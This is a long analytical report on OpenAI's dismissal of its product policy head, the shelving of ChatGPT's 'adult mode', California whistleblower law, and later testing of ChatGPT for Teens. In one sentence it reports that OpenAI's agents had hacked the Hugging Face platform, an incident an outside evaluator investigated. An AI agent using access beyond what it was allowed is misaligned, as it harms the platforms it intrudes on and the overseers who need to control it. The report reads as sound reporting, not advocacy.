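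But adult mode was not an ordinary launch, because the chief executive had publicly promised it and given a date. If disputes that large are under way in only two months out of twelve, the factor is 6, and the same person should go from 10% to 40%. So the timing is evidence, and its strength depends mostly on how unusual this dispute was inside OpenAI, which her colleagues would know much better than the public does.

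No one has reported when she raised her objections. She may have raised them in October and heard nothing more, or raised them again the week before her leave.

Some other staff and members of the Expert Council also objected to adult mode, and no outlet has reported that OpenAI dismissed any of them for it. The comparison is imperfect because they were mostly outsiders or less senior than Beiermeister. OpenAI also didn't obviously need to fire her to launch the product, since her team apparently had no recognised power to stop a launch and executives could have gone ahead despite her objections. But an adviser who keeps objecting can slow things down in a company that likes agreement, and her warnings would have looked very bad for OpenAI if the launch had gone wrong.

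OpenAI shelved adult mode in March anyway. This says little about what anyone intended in January.

It seems unlikely that OpenAI made up the complaint, since that would have required several people to go along with it and left records that a court could order the company to hand over. A more plausible version of the retaliation theory is that somebody made a real complaint and OpenAI treated it more harshly than it would have treated the same complaint against an executive who supported the launch. In that case, the stated ground would be true but incomplete, because she would have kept her job if she hadn't opposed the launch.

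Outsiders can't easily rule out that possibility, because both sides could be sincere even if it were true. The person who signed the dismissal might believe that adult mode had nothing to do with it. People are often more forgiving of colleagues they find helpful, without realizing it.

### What evidence would settle it?

| Evidence | Would suggest retaliation | Would suggest unrelated misconduct |
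|---|---|---|
| The complaint | Somebody went looking for it after she objected | It came before her objections |
| The investigation | It was run by people who wanted adult mode launched, or nobody asked for her side | Somebody independent heard both sides and upheld the complaint in writing |
| Comparable cases | Other executives kept their jobs after similar findings | OpenAI also fired people who had never opposed a launch |
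| Executives' messages | They discussed adult mode when deciding her future | They discussed only the complaint |

The comparable cases would probably be the most useful, because they could show whether Beiermeister's punishment was unusually harsh, even if the complaint was real and the investigation looked proper. None of this evidence is public. Without it, the suspicion of retaliation is reasonable but unsubstantiated, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's denial.

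OpenAI denied retaliation again in autumn 2026, when it fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said they had mishandled sensitive information, an allegation much more closely related to their safety work than the discrimination allegation against Beiermeister was to her work. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Wang said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's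 email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. The three published a four-page letter, so the public knows far more of their side than of Beiermeister's. OpenAI also said a little about its process, citing a "thorough investigation" in a post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firings as an excuse to end METR's access, but METR is among the evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November. Wang wrote that they were "not the first" people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. That may be true, but a second disputed firing, on different grounds and in a different part of the company, adds only a little to the case that Beiermeister's was retaliation.

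### Does California law protect an objection to a product?

Most employees in California work at will, so their employer can fire them for a poor reason or no reason, but not for an illegal one. An executive who tells her colleagues that a product is unwise, distasteful or bad for the brand has no special protection, because the law protects only certain kinds of complaint.

The main protection is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which bars retaliation against employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal, even if they are wrong about the law. Smith (2026) notes that it applies to almost every employer in the state and to reports about almost any law. An employee can report to a government agency, or to someone at the company who has authority over her or the power to investigate or correct the problem. She is protected even if making such reports is part of her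 job, which is important for someone paid to point out risks.

Beiermeister would have difficulty showing that her concerns were about something illegal. She was reportedly concerned that OpenAI could not keep adult material from teenagers or block child-exploitation content well enough. The second concern sounds closer to a crime, but both were partly predictions about a product that had not launched. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026, fits her concerns poorly. Its rules on sexual content cover explicit images and telling minors to engage in sexual conduct, and they apply to users the operator knows are minors. Adult mode was going to be text, and she was worried about the minors OpenAI had failed to recognise.

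It would also matter whom she told. The press reports say "colleagues", which could mean the executives in charge of the launch or coworkers she talked to informally.

A lawsuit against another AI company shows how lawyers try to overcome the first difficulty. Elon Musk's xAI fired Devin Kim, an engineer, in September 2025. He had complained that its chatbot Grok was racially biased and might help people make weapons. In Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed in June, his lawyers connect these concerns to particular laws. They link the weapons concern to a federal statute on distributing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and the bias concern to a California policy against discrimination in AI systems. They also argue that he believed xAI was misleading consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased, which would breach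 consumer protection law.

Beiermeister might also have used the consumer argument. If she told her superiors that OpenAI was promising parents a barrier it knew didn't work, she would have been reporting customer deception as well as objecting to a product. Nobody has reported that she put it that way.

Kim alleges that he sent a written report to xAI's legal department, that the manager who fired him had called AI safety "useless", and that this manager kept changing his explanation afterwards. No similar details have come out about Beiermeister's dismissal, and OpenAI's reported account of it has stayed the same.

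If a court did accept that she had made a protected report, the rules of proof would help her. She would have to show only that the report contributed to her dismissal, even if it wasn't the main cause. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. This suits the theory that the complaint against her was real but OpenAI's response was harsh, because OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired her over the complaint even without her report, not just that the complaint existed.

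Timing carries more weight in law than as ordinary evidence because section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which covers the same reports, creates a presumption of retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of one. Ninety days from Altman's announcement on 14 October ended on 12 January, so a protected report made any time after the announcement would probably fall inside the window. OpenAI could rebut the presumption, most obviously by producing the complaint and its investigation.

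CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for employers, adds that firing someone for reporting a legal violation to the authorities would probably count as wrongful termination in violation of public policy even without the statute. Kim's lawyers make that claim as well. A wrongful termination claim of this kind also depends on a public policy set down in law, so it doesn't cover an objection that was only about good judgment.

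### The 2025 frontier AI law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sounds better suited to an AI executive. It passed in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, days before OpenAI fired Beiermeister. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the law as protecting covered employees who report illegal activities or safety violations. Someone who read only that description might think the law covered adult mode.

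SB 53's whistleblower protection almost certainly doesn't apply to Beiermeister's case. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a breach of it, but only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. A covered employee is one whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds this definition ambiguous. Beiermeister might have met it, since her team advertised for specialists in biological and cyber risks.

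Her case would not have met the definition of a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that exposed millions of 15-year-olds to erotica would cause harm across millions of separate conversations, and the listed kinds don't include anything like it.

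Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the act for being so narrow. The criticism is fair if the act was meant to protect people who warn about AI harms in general. But the legislature was aiming at rare disasters, so harm to teenagers from an ordinary consumer product was never likely to qualify.

According to the act's text on Counsel Stack, the people it covers can take their concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the issue. The California Legislature also required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and made attorney's fees available to employees who win. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* confirms that the act leaves section 1102.5 intact, so everyone else keeps that older protection.

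Both laws protect people who raise concerns inside the company or with the government. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, making this point about the autumn firings. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private outside groups, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. Beiermeister's position would be stronger than the researchers' on this point, because the objections the Journal reported were internal.

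No lawsuit or agency complaint by Beiermeister is publicly known, but that isn't an admission. She may have decided that years of litigation weren't worth it, signed a settlement, or agreed to private arbitration, and complaints to state agencies often aren't made public. She also still has time to sue. Kim sued almost nine months after his dismissal, and the limit for a claim of wrongful termination in violation of public policy is generally two years, which would give her until early January 2028. A lawsuit would be the most likely way for the complaint against her and the investigation to become public.

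### Founders Fund

In July 2026, it was announced that Beiermeister was joining Founders Fund as a partner. Peter Thiel co-founded both the firm and Palantir, where she had spent seven years, so the firm had people who could judge her from long experience and not just from news reports. The firm evidently didn't think the allegation disqualified her, but this is only weak evidence in her favour, because investors who had known her for years might have believed her without seeing any of OpenAI's evidence.

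At Founders Fund, she invests in early-stage companies in AI infrastructure, AI agents, defence, energy and biotech. Her biography on the firm's site covers OpenAI in half a sentence and omits how she left.

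## Who stopped adult mode after she left?

OpenAI stopped adult mode less than three months after Beiermeister left. The company hasn't said publicly who made the decision, and several of the groups that the press credits had been objecting for months without success.

In January, the month it fired Beiermeister, OpenAI briefed its Expert Council on its progress on adult mode. All eight members opposed it, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They thought that people could become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that produced erotica, and that minors would get around the age checks. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach".

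That phrase appeared in many headlines. It is crude, but people in a crisis may give more weight to what a chatbot says if they feel romantically attached to it, so a bad answer from it could do more damage than the same answer from a homework helper.

OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead, and it was entitled to because it had never given the council a vote on products. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI's announcement introducing the members, describes their role as "to advise us, pose questions" and help define what healthy use of AI looks like.

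### From December to "on hold"

| When | Launch plan |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | December 2025 |
| December 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
| Early March 2026 | Later, with no date |
| Mid-March 2026 | In about a month, according to the Journal's reporting |
| 26 March 2026 | On hold indefinitely |

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced the first delay at a press briefing on a new model, GPT-5.2. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* reported that the company wanted to improve its age prediction before the launch.

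In early March OpenAI gave a different reason. A spokesperson told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was postponing adult mode to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and more personal. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* reported that OpenAI still wanted to release it. According to The Decoder, the company also acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay.

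Later that month, the Journal published its account of the council's warnings. Tangermann, relaying that account, wrote that OpenAI was still going ahead and hoped to launch in about a month.

On 26 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, as the Reuters reporter Akash Sriram noted. OpenAI confirmed to the paper that the feature, known internally as "Citron mode", was on hold. It said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision about a product. There was not yet enough "empirical evidence", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that when the news agency AFP asked for more, OpenAI had "nothing further to add".

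None of this coverage includes the research's design, its length, or the result that would let the launch go ahead. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the research is a serious condition for the launch or a polite way of cancelling it. A study of emotional attachment would need to run for many months, so the lack of published results doesn't yet mean much.

In September 2026, A Crítica described adult mode as postponed but not cancelled, and noted that OpenAI would also have to deal with different laws on children and online content in every country where it offers ChatGPT. There is no sign of a launch since then. The 27 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* covers connecting the chatbot to iCloud email and calendars, which is much closer to the work the company said in March it wanted to do. As far as outsiders can tell, adult mode was still on hold in early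 December 2026.

The demand is still there. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) cites a finding from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute that about one in five American adults have used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner. Tracey Follows, a futurist Axios interviewed, expected smaller and less corporate companies to serve them. If she is right, some of these people will use products with weaker safeguards than ChatGPT's, and preventing that was the best argument for adult mode.

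### Who had the deciding influence?

Nearly everything known about the decision comes from the Financial Times report and its anonymous sources, and the outlets that retold it don't agree on what mattered most. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* treats criticism from investors and resistance inside the company as decisive. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says the investors "may have been" decisive. Business Today (2026), one of the fullest summaries, lists the pressures without ranking them.

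In mid-March, OpenAI was still planning to launch adult mode, but by March 26 it had stopped. Anything that was already true in January therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may be part of it, because pressure can build up.

The council is the clearest example. Its unanimous objection in January wasn't enough by itself to stop the feature, because OpenAI kept working on it for about two more months. But in March OpenAI said it needed to understand emotional attachment better, which is very close to what the council had told it. The company may have come to agree with the council, or it may have decided on other grounds and used the council's concern as a respectable explanation.

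Employees had more leverage because OpenAI needed them to build adult mode. Some doubted that an erotic chatbot fitted the company's mission of making AI that benefits humanity, and Business Today reported internal debates over whether to scrap the feature. One former senior employee told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to his decision to leave. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections," he said. The former employee was probably not Beiermeister, since Engadget refers to the person as "he" and she didn't choose to leave. But staff had been uneasy since the autumn, and that hadn't stopped the project either.

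#### Trouble with the models

OpenAI had spent years training its models to avoid sexual material, and two people familiar with the work told the Financial Times that it was difficult to get them to write it well. A model learns to write erotica from examples, and a large collection of erotica contains plenty that OpenAI would not want to reproduce. According to The Next Web, models trained on such data also generated scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. Business Today says the difficulty was in cleaning the training data. Both accounts could be right, since a model can easily reproduce material left in its training data.

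This problem involved rules as well as engineering. OpenAI could forbid its model to write about incest, but then the model couldn't retell the story of Oedipus. If the model may mention incest in a tragedy, it has to recognise when a user wants such content for arousal. Somebody has to define that distinction before an engineer can test whether the model applies it. At OpenAI, that job would probably have fallen to model policy, with product policy deciding what users were allowed to ask for.

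The age check wasn't ready either, and the reports conflict on how much this mattered. Business Today wrote that adult mode would "likely" have required users to verify they were over 18, while The Next Web wrote that OpenAI was relying on age prediction instead of hard identity checks.

Technical trouble explains the delays better than it explains the indefinite hold. A company that wants a product usually keeps working on it until it's ready, as OpenAI said it was doing with age prediction. But each extra month made adult mode more expensive, which would have counted against it once executives started looking for projects to cut.

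#### Lawsuits and regulators

By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits from people who alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death. The Next Web reported that OpenAI listed these cases among the top risks to its business in a financial document it disclosed to investors the same week it shelved adult mode. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was looking into how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies could harm children. Several states had passed or proposed laws requiring platforms to verify users' ages before showing adult material.

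No outlet has reported that a regulator or a judge told OpenAI to drop the feature. The Raine family's lawsuit and the federal inquiry both predated Altman's promise, so he presumably knew about them when he made it. By March, though, there were more lawsuits, and xAI had been condemned around the world over Grok's fake sexual images of real people, including children. A worried investor might not have cared much that OpenAI's plan was limited to text.

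#### Investors

Two people told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Rough arithmetic shows what they may have meant. ChatGPT had 50 million paying subscribers at the time, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Suppose, using two invented figures, that adult mode had increased that number by 5% and that each new subscriber paid $20 a month.

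50,000,000 × 0.05 × $20 × 12 = $600 million a year

The $600 million, which would please most companies, was about half of one per cent of the $110 billion in new investment that OpenAI had announced the month before. The investors had little reason to accept a scandal involving children in return for it.

Investors also had better timing than the council and the staff. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock market listing as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, so investors' opinion of the company mattered more than usual. Gus Hurwitz, a legal academic at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that this was no time to "spook potential investors" with legal or political uncertainty.

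Still, nobody has named these investors. The reports describe pointed questions from them, not instructions, and don't establish that any of them threatened to withhold money.

#### The retreat from consumer projects

Adult mode was one of several things OpenAI gave up that month. On 24 March, two days before the Financial Times report, it announced that it was closing Sora, the video app it had launched six months earlier. Disney had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal to put its characters in Sora, but the deal collapsed. OpenAI also scaled back Instant Checkout, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. The company wanted to concentrate on business customers, coding tools and a "super app" that would combine them with ChatGPT, and to drop what executives called "side quests".

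This explanation fits the timing best. Axios noted that Altman had announced erotica amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. A feature that keeps people chatting appeals to a company worried about that decline, but much less to one trying to sell software to banks. Hurwitz thought adult mode should be seen first as "simply a pure business decision", like the end of Sora.

The comparison with Sora is limited because Sora used enormous amounts of computing power relative to its revenue, while an erotic story costs OpenAI about as much to generate as any other story of the same length. The company wasn't short of people either. TechSpot reported that it planned to double its workforce to around 8,000. So "focus" can't have meant only saving resources, and probably also meant not having to use executives' time and the company's reputation to defend erotica. Public pressure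 also made adult mode easy to cut. Jessica Ji, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that public pressure over children's safety and mental health had grown continuously since Altman's announcement.

The most plausible account is that the change of strategy and the investors determined when OpenAI stopped, and that technical problems had left it with nothing ready to launch before then. Staff and advisers had argued against the feature well before March, so executives who wanted to drop it already had arguments to use. This is only an inference from dates and second-hand reports, and new evidence, such as a leaked email from late March, could overturn it.

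### Did the product policy team have a part in it?

Business Today, Engadget, The Next Web and Axios described the shelving of adult mode without mentioning the product policy team. Axios came closest, citing concerns from "internal teams" about safety measures. That phrase might include product policy, but it could just as well mean safety researchers or lawyers.

Their silence doesn't prove that the team did nothing. If Beiermeister's former colleagues had spent February pointing out in meetings that the age check still didn't work, a newspaper would probably have called them "employees" without naming their team. Advisers' influence is often hard to see from outside because someone else announces the decisions they shape.

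The first delay is the best evidence that her team had some influence. When Simo moved the launch from December to the first quarter, Beiermeister was still employed at OpenAI, though she may already have been on leave. Better age prediction would also have addressed one of her reported objections, so she or her team may have won that argument. But no report connects her to the delay, and the engineers building the software could have asked for more time on their own.

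### Being right and having a veto

Beiermeister opposed adult mode, OpenAI fired her, and OpenAI then shelved adult mode, partly for reasons that sound like hers. The shelving could be read as a vindication, but it supports three possible conclusions to very different degrees: that other people shared her concerns, that the concerns were correct, and that her team could have blocked the launch.

Other people shared her concerns. The council, some of the staff and eventually the company itself worried about teenagers getting access or users becoming too attached. As far as anyone knows, the council members reached their view without her help. Investors are a weaker example, because they reportedly worried mainly about OpenAI's reputation and how little the product would earn. They wanted the same outcome, but they might have accepted a risky product if it were very profitable.

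It is harder to say whether she was correct. Because of the reported 12% error rate, Engadget wrote that the council's concerns "appear to have been well-founded". That is fair for the worry about teenagers, unless OpenAI had planned an identity check for everyone. The trouble with incest and bestiality also makes her reported worry about child-exploitation content more believable, since a model that breaks one content limit may break another. There is no evidence about whether adult mode would have caused emotional harm, because OpenAI shelved it before anyone outside the company used it.

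Shelving adult mode isn't evidence that it was dangerous. OpenAI scaled back its shopping feature in the same month, and that isn't generally taken as proof that shopping is unsafe.

OpenAI's request for more research partly supports Beiermeister's case. In October Altman had written that the company could "safely relax" its restrictions, but in March the company said it lacked the evidence to decide. OpenAI thereby conceded that it had promised the product before knowing whether it was safe, though not that erotica harms people. If Beiermeister was asking for a delay until the safeguards worked, OpenAI ended up close to her position.

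The shelving is almost no evidence that her team could have blocked the launch. The decision came more than two months after she left, and no report says that her team made it or had to approve it. Earlier events count against her team having that power. Her objections didn't end the project while she worked there, and in January OpenAI was telling its council that it would go ahead. A company would be unlikely to do that if its head of product policy had a recognised veto and had already said no.

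She could have had a veto without anybody noticing if OpenAI, like some companies, asked for formal approval only once a product was finished. Adult mode never got that far, so product policy would never have had occasion to use it.

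## What has the team done since January 2026?

OpenAI kept hiring for product policy after it fired Beiermeister, and kept publishing the kind of rules the team writes. The team is probably busy, but executives could still be ignoring it. OpenAI has not publicly named a successor, so outsiders don't know whether the team has a new head or what rank that person would hold.

### Who replaced Beiermeister?

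On 13 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to Governor Gavin Newsom of California. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) gives O'Leary's title as vice president of global policy. The job is about governments and laws, not what people may do with ChatGPT, so it differs from Beiermeister's old job, although the rank is the same and the titles are similar.

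Josh Lawson is a more plausible candidate, because his speaker biography from Stanford says he leads product policy work at OpenAI. But the biography is undated, so it could describe the new head of the team or someone who held a senior post under Beiermeister.

If OpenAI gave the job to someone more junior than Beiermeister, the team lost influence even if its duties stayed the same. A vice president can object to another vice president's launch roughly as an equal, while a manager two levels down has to persuade a boss to do it.

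It is also unclear who the head of the team reports to. Fuller placed product policy in the strategy organisation in 2025, but OpenAI has since changed many of the executives around it. Bloomberg reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, moved to special projects in April 2026 and now reports directly to Altman. Fidji Simo, who had announced the first delay to adult mode, went on medical leave. The Decoder reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over product strategy, at first as a stand-in for Simo, and that Nick Turley moved from running ChatGPT to the division that serves businesses. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would lead both research and safety.

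None of this coverage mentions product policy, but the team works by persuading other people, so it depends heavily on who those people are. If its advisers had spent two years winning Turley's trust, they would have had to start again with someone else. Putting most products under Brockman might help the team, since it would have fewer executives to persuade, or hurt it if he isn't interested.

### The job postings, before and after

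OpenAI usually describes the team at the top of its job postings and reuses the wording from one posting to the next. A change in that wording could reflect a change in the team's duties.

| Posting | Date | The team's work | Products named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to product teams | April 2025 | "development, implementation, enforcement, and communication" of policies | Include Sora |
| Child safety | Online by 3 February 2026 | The same four nouns | Include Sora |
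| Youth | 28 July 2026 | The same four nouns | Include Codex, not Sora |
| Cybersecurity and biosecurity | Undated, but probably after March 2026 | The same four duties, as verbs | Include Codex, not Sora |
| Outside partnerships | September 2026 | The same four nouns | Include Codex, not Sora |
| Applied scientist | Online in early December 2026 | "develops and implements" policies | None |

For most of the year, only the list of products changed. OpenAI added Codex, its coding tool, and removed Sora after deciding to close it. The child safety posting is hard to use for comparing the team before and after the firing because OpenAI could have written it at either time.

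*Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, the posting in the last row, describes the team's policies as ones that "shape how OpenAI's technology is built and used". The older postings covered only the policies that "govern use" of the services. The new description also leaves out enforcement and communication.

I doubt that product policy has gained a say in how OpenAI makes its models or lost the job of penalising users. Fuller's team was already advising on products while they were still being designed, so it had some say in how OpenAI built them. The company also still wants the team's cybersecurity, biosecurity and youth specialists to write enforcement protocols. A manager recruiting a social scientist has an obvious reason to write about research and leave out account bans.

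OpenAI used the same four nouns while a vice president was running the team and after firing her, so wording like this is weak evidence of how much executives listen to the team.

### What the new specialists would decide

The individual job descriptions are more useful because they list tasks. But OpenAI may not have filled all these posts, and a description can make a job sound better than it is.

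| Post | What the person would set or help to set | Role in launches |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The boundary between security research and abuse | Evaluates launches and writes guidance for them |
| Biosecurity | The same boundary in biology, and criteria for access to stronger tools | Evaluates launches and makes recommendations |
| Youth | Standards for products that under-18s use | Helps other teams to agree on launches |
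| Outside partnerships | How advisory councils and research partnerships run | None stated |
| Applied scientist | How to study AI's effects on people | None stated, but the findings inform product decisions |

Two of the postings mention "launch decisions", which is the closest any of them comes to describing real authority. OpenAI wants the cybersecurity specialist to work with other teams to "translate complex cyber risk into practical product policy", standards, enforcement guidance and launch decisions. The biosecurity posting has almost the same sentence. This could mean that product policy helps make launch decisions, or only that it gives an assessment to whoever makes them.

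The rest of the text supports the weaker meaning. The cybersecurity specialist would share the work with eight other groups, and the biosecurity specialist with nine. OpenAI also wants the biosecurity specialist to be able to write "launch recommendations", and a person with the power to approve a launch wouldn't need to recommend it. Catastrophic risks fall under the separate Preparedness Framework, and the biosecurity specialist would only be a partner in that work.

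OpenAI wants to offer its more capable biological tools only to people it has vetted. The specialist would help design the vetting, including what a laboratory must prove, how much access it then gets, and when OpenAI should check it again. A virologist and someone who wants to harm people could send ChatGPT the same question about growing a virus, and OpenAI couldn't tell them apart from the wording alone. In the posting, it therefore tells applicants to think about "actor, environment, and trajectory", meaning who is asking, which institution supervises them, and how their requests have changed over time.

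Such criteria have more force than advice about a launch, which an executive can overrule. A laboratory that fails them doesn't get the tool unless someone makes an exception. If the product policy team writes the criteria, it has power over which customers get the tool, but not over whether OpenAI builds it.

The youth post seems broader than the child safety post OpenAI advertised earlier. Both involve policies on how products are "designed, launched, and operated". The earlier post listed exploitation, grooming and harmful content as risks. The youth post lists learning, privacy, well-being and family involvement, and adds "product requirements" to what the hire would write. The work has moved some way from keeping criminals out towards deciding what a good product for a 14-year-old would be like. That brings the team closer to the people who build the products, who will have their own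 views on that question.

Neither the partnerships lead nor the outsiders would have a say over launches. Advisory councils are to give "structured input", and OpenAI asks for someone who can keep them clear about the "purpose, scope, and limitations" of their role. The lead would also prepare briefings for senior executives. If someone had held this job in January 2026, they would have had to record what OpenAI did with the Expert Council's unanimous objection to adult mode, which would have made the objection harder to forget but wouldn't have stopped anything.

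The partnerships post pays $302,000 to $335,000 plus equity, more than the cybersecurity and biosecurity posts, which pay $261,000 to $290,000.

The applied scientist may matter most for adult mode. OpenAI wants this person to run randomised experiments and other studies on how AI affects well-being, social connection and trust, using data from its own products. When the company shelved adult mode in March, it said it needed long-term research on emotional attachment before deciding. It hasn't said that this scientist would do that research, and the posting doesn't mention erotica. But if the research does end up in product policy, the team would have considerable influence even without a veto, because it would control much of the evidence in any future argument about a launch.

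### What people may sell through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), updated on 11 May, list what merchants may not sell or promote through its shopping features. They apply to product listings, merchants and the web pages ChatGPT links to. OpenAI had scaled back purchasing inside ChatGPT two months earlier, but it still needed rules for shops whose goods appear there.

The list bans pornography, paid adult subscriptions, sex toys and fetish products, most of which adults can legally buy in many countries. Seven months earlier, Altman had promised to treat adults like adults. The usage policies allow the romance novelist from the earlier example to ask ChatGPT for an explicit scene, but she might not be allowed to sell the finished book through ChatGPT, because the ban covers "explicit sexual content" and has no exception for literature. I doubt OpenAI would remove an ordinary romance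 novel, though the wording would allow it to.

These rules don't necessarily reflect anyone's view of sex, though. OpenAI also bans alcohol, tobacco, pepper spray and breast milk. It separately bans things like cryptocurrency sales, timeshares and bail bonds because payment networks commonly restrict them. The product policy team could do little about that part of the rulebook, even with a veto over everything OpenAI makes.

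Banning all drinks above 0.5% alcohol also saves OpenAI work. If ChatGPT sold wine, OpenAI would have to be sure that the buyer was an adult, using the same age checks that were giving it trouble elsewhere.

OpenAI doesn't credit any team with these policies, but this is the kind of work product policy does, so the team probably wrote them or had a large part in writing them. They also give the company more freedom than the usage policies do. OpenAI may remove a product or a seller "for any reason", whereas under the usage policies it withholds access to its services where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary.

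### ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT for Teens, the biggest new product in the team's area, came out on 18 August 2026. It is meant to encourage teenagers to use ChatGPT for schoolwork and discourage them from using it for companionship. Fortune (2026) noted that they were already using it for both.

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and features rather than a separate app. OpenAI turns it on for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to someone aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that the chatbot "should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence", or suggest that it has feelings or consciousness. Earlier rules had mainly blocked romantic and sexual roleplay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, the model also shouldn't call itself a friend.

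To enforce these limits, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it released for ChatGPT earlier that month, to avoid romantic roleplay with teenagers and not to present itself as a replacement for relationships with people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that the company also added protections outside the model. A setting called "Reduce sensitive content" is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off.

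It is hard to tell how much of this came from product policy. The announcement doesn't mention the team. The youth specialist can't have contributed much, since OpenAI advertised the job only three weeks before the launch. Rules for how the model talks belong at least partly to model policy and the shared Model Spec.

### Testing the teenage version

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts from 13 July to 17 August. After the launch, it tested the new version with the same prompts from 25 August to 28 September. The results came out on 7 October.

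The institute found that ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, as it had before the launch. ChatGPT's answers about puberty, coming out and family conflict were mostly age-appropriate.

ChatGPT's limits were weaker when the romance was implied. It turned down "I want to kiss you", but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the partner. When a 13-year-old confessed to a crush, it said it couldn't return the feeling but they could keep chatting in a friendly way, and it added a blue heart. A filter that looks for kissing will miss a jealous question, which may be a better sign that a teenager thinks of the chatbot as a boyfriend.

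Violent roleplay exposed a different fault, in the model's behavior rather than the written rule. The new rules forbid violent roleplay for under-18s even when nothing graphic happens. When asked to act out a scene with a woman threatening herself with a gun, ChatGPT stated the rule correctly and refused in one sentence, then began narrating the scene in the next.

The institute also tested how ChatGPT responded when a teenager seemed to be in danger. Child psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for crisis help, and testers scored the answers.

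| Share of the 201 answers in which ChatGPT | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

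The drop from 77% to 74% is about six answers, which could easily be chance. The drop in hotlines is about 20 answers, and much of it came from prompts about depression, where the share fell from 63% to 3%. The rise in the fourth row may well be deliberate, since OpenAI had told its models the previous December to send teenagers to people they trust offline. But teenagers need the hotline when the adults they would normally trust are the problem.

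The design can't show that the teenage version caused any of this. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, and the institute acknowledges that the tests couldn't separate the two effects. It also didn't calculate how often its scorers agreed.

The alerts to parents did worst. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts for four invented teenagers, linked each to a parent's account, and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent got an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the accounts had been linked for longer than that, but others hadn't, which made the test harder to pass than it looked. On older accounts, where testers had been discussing these subjects for weeks, parents received four alerts in all. The alerts about eating disorders, which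 OpenAI had announced on 18 August, started working on 10 September.

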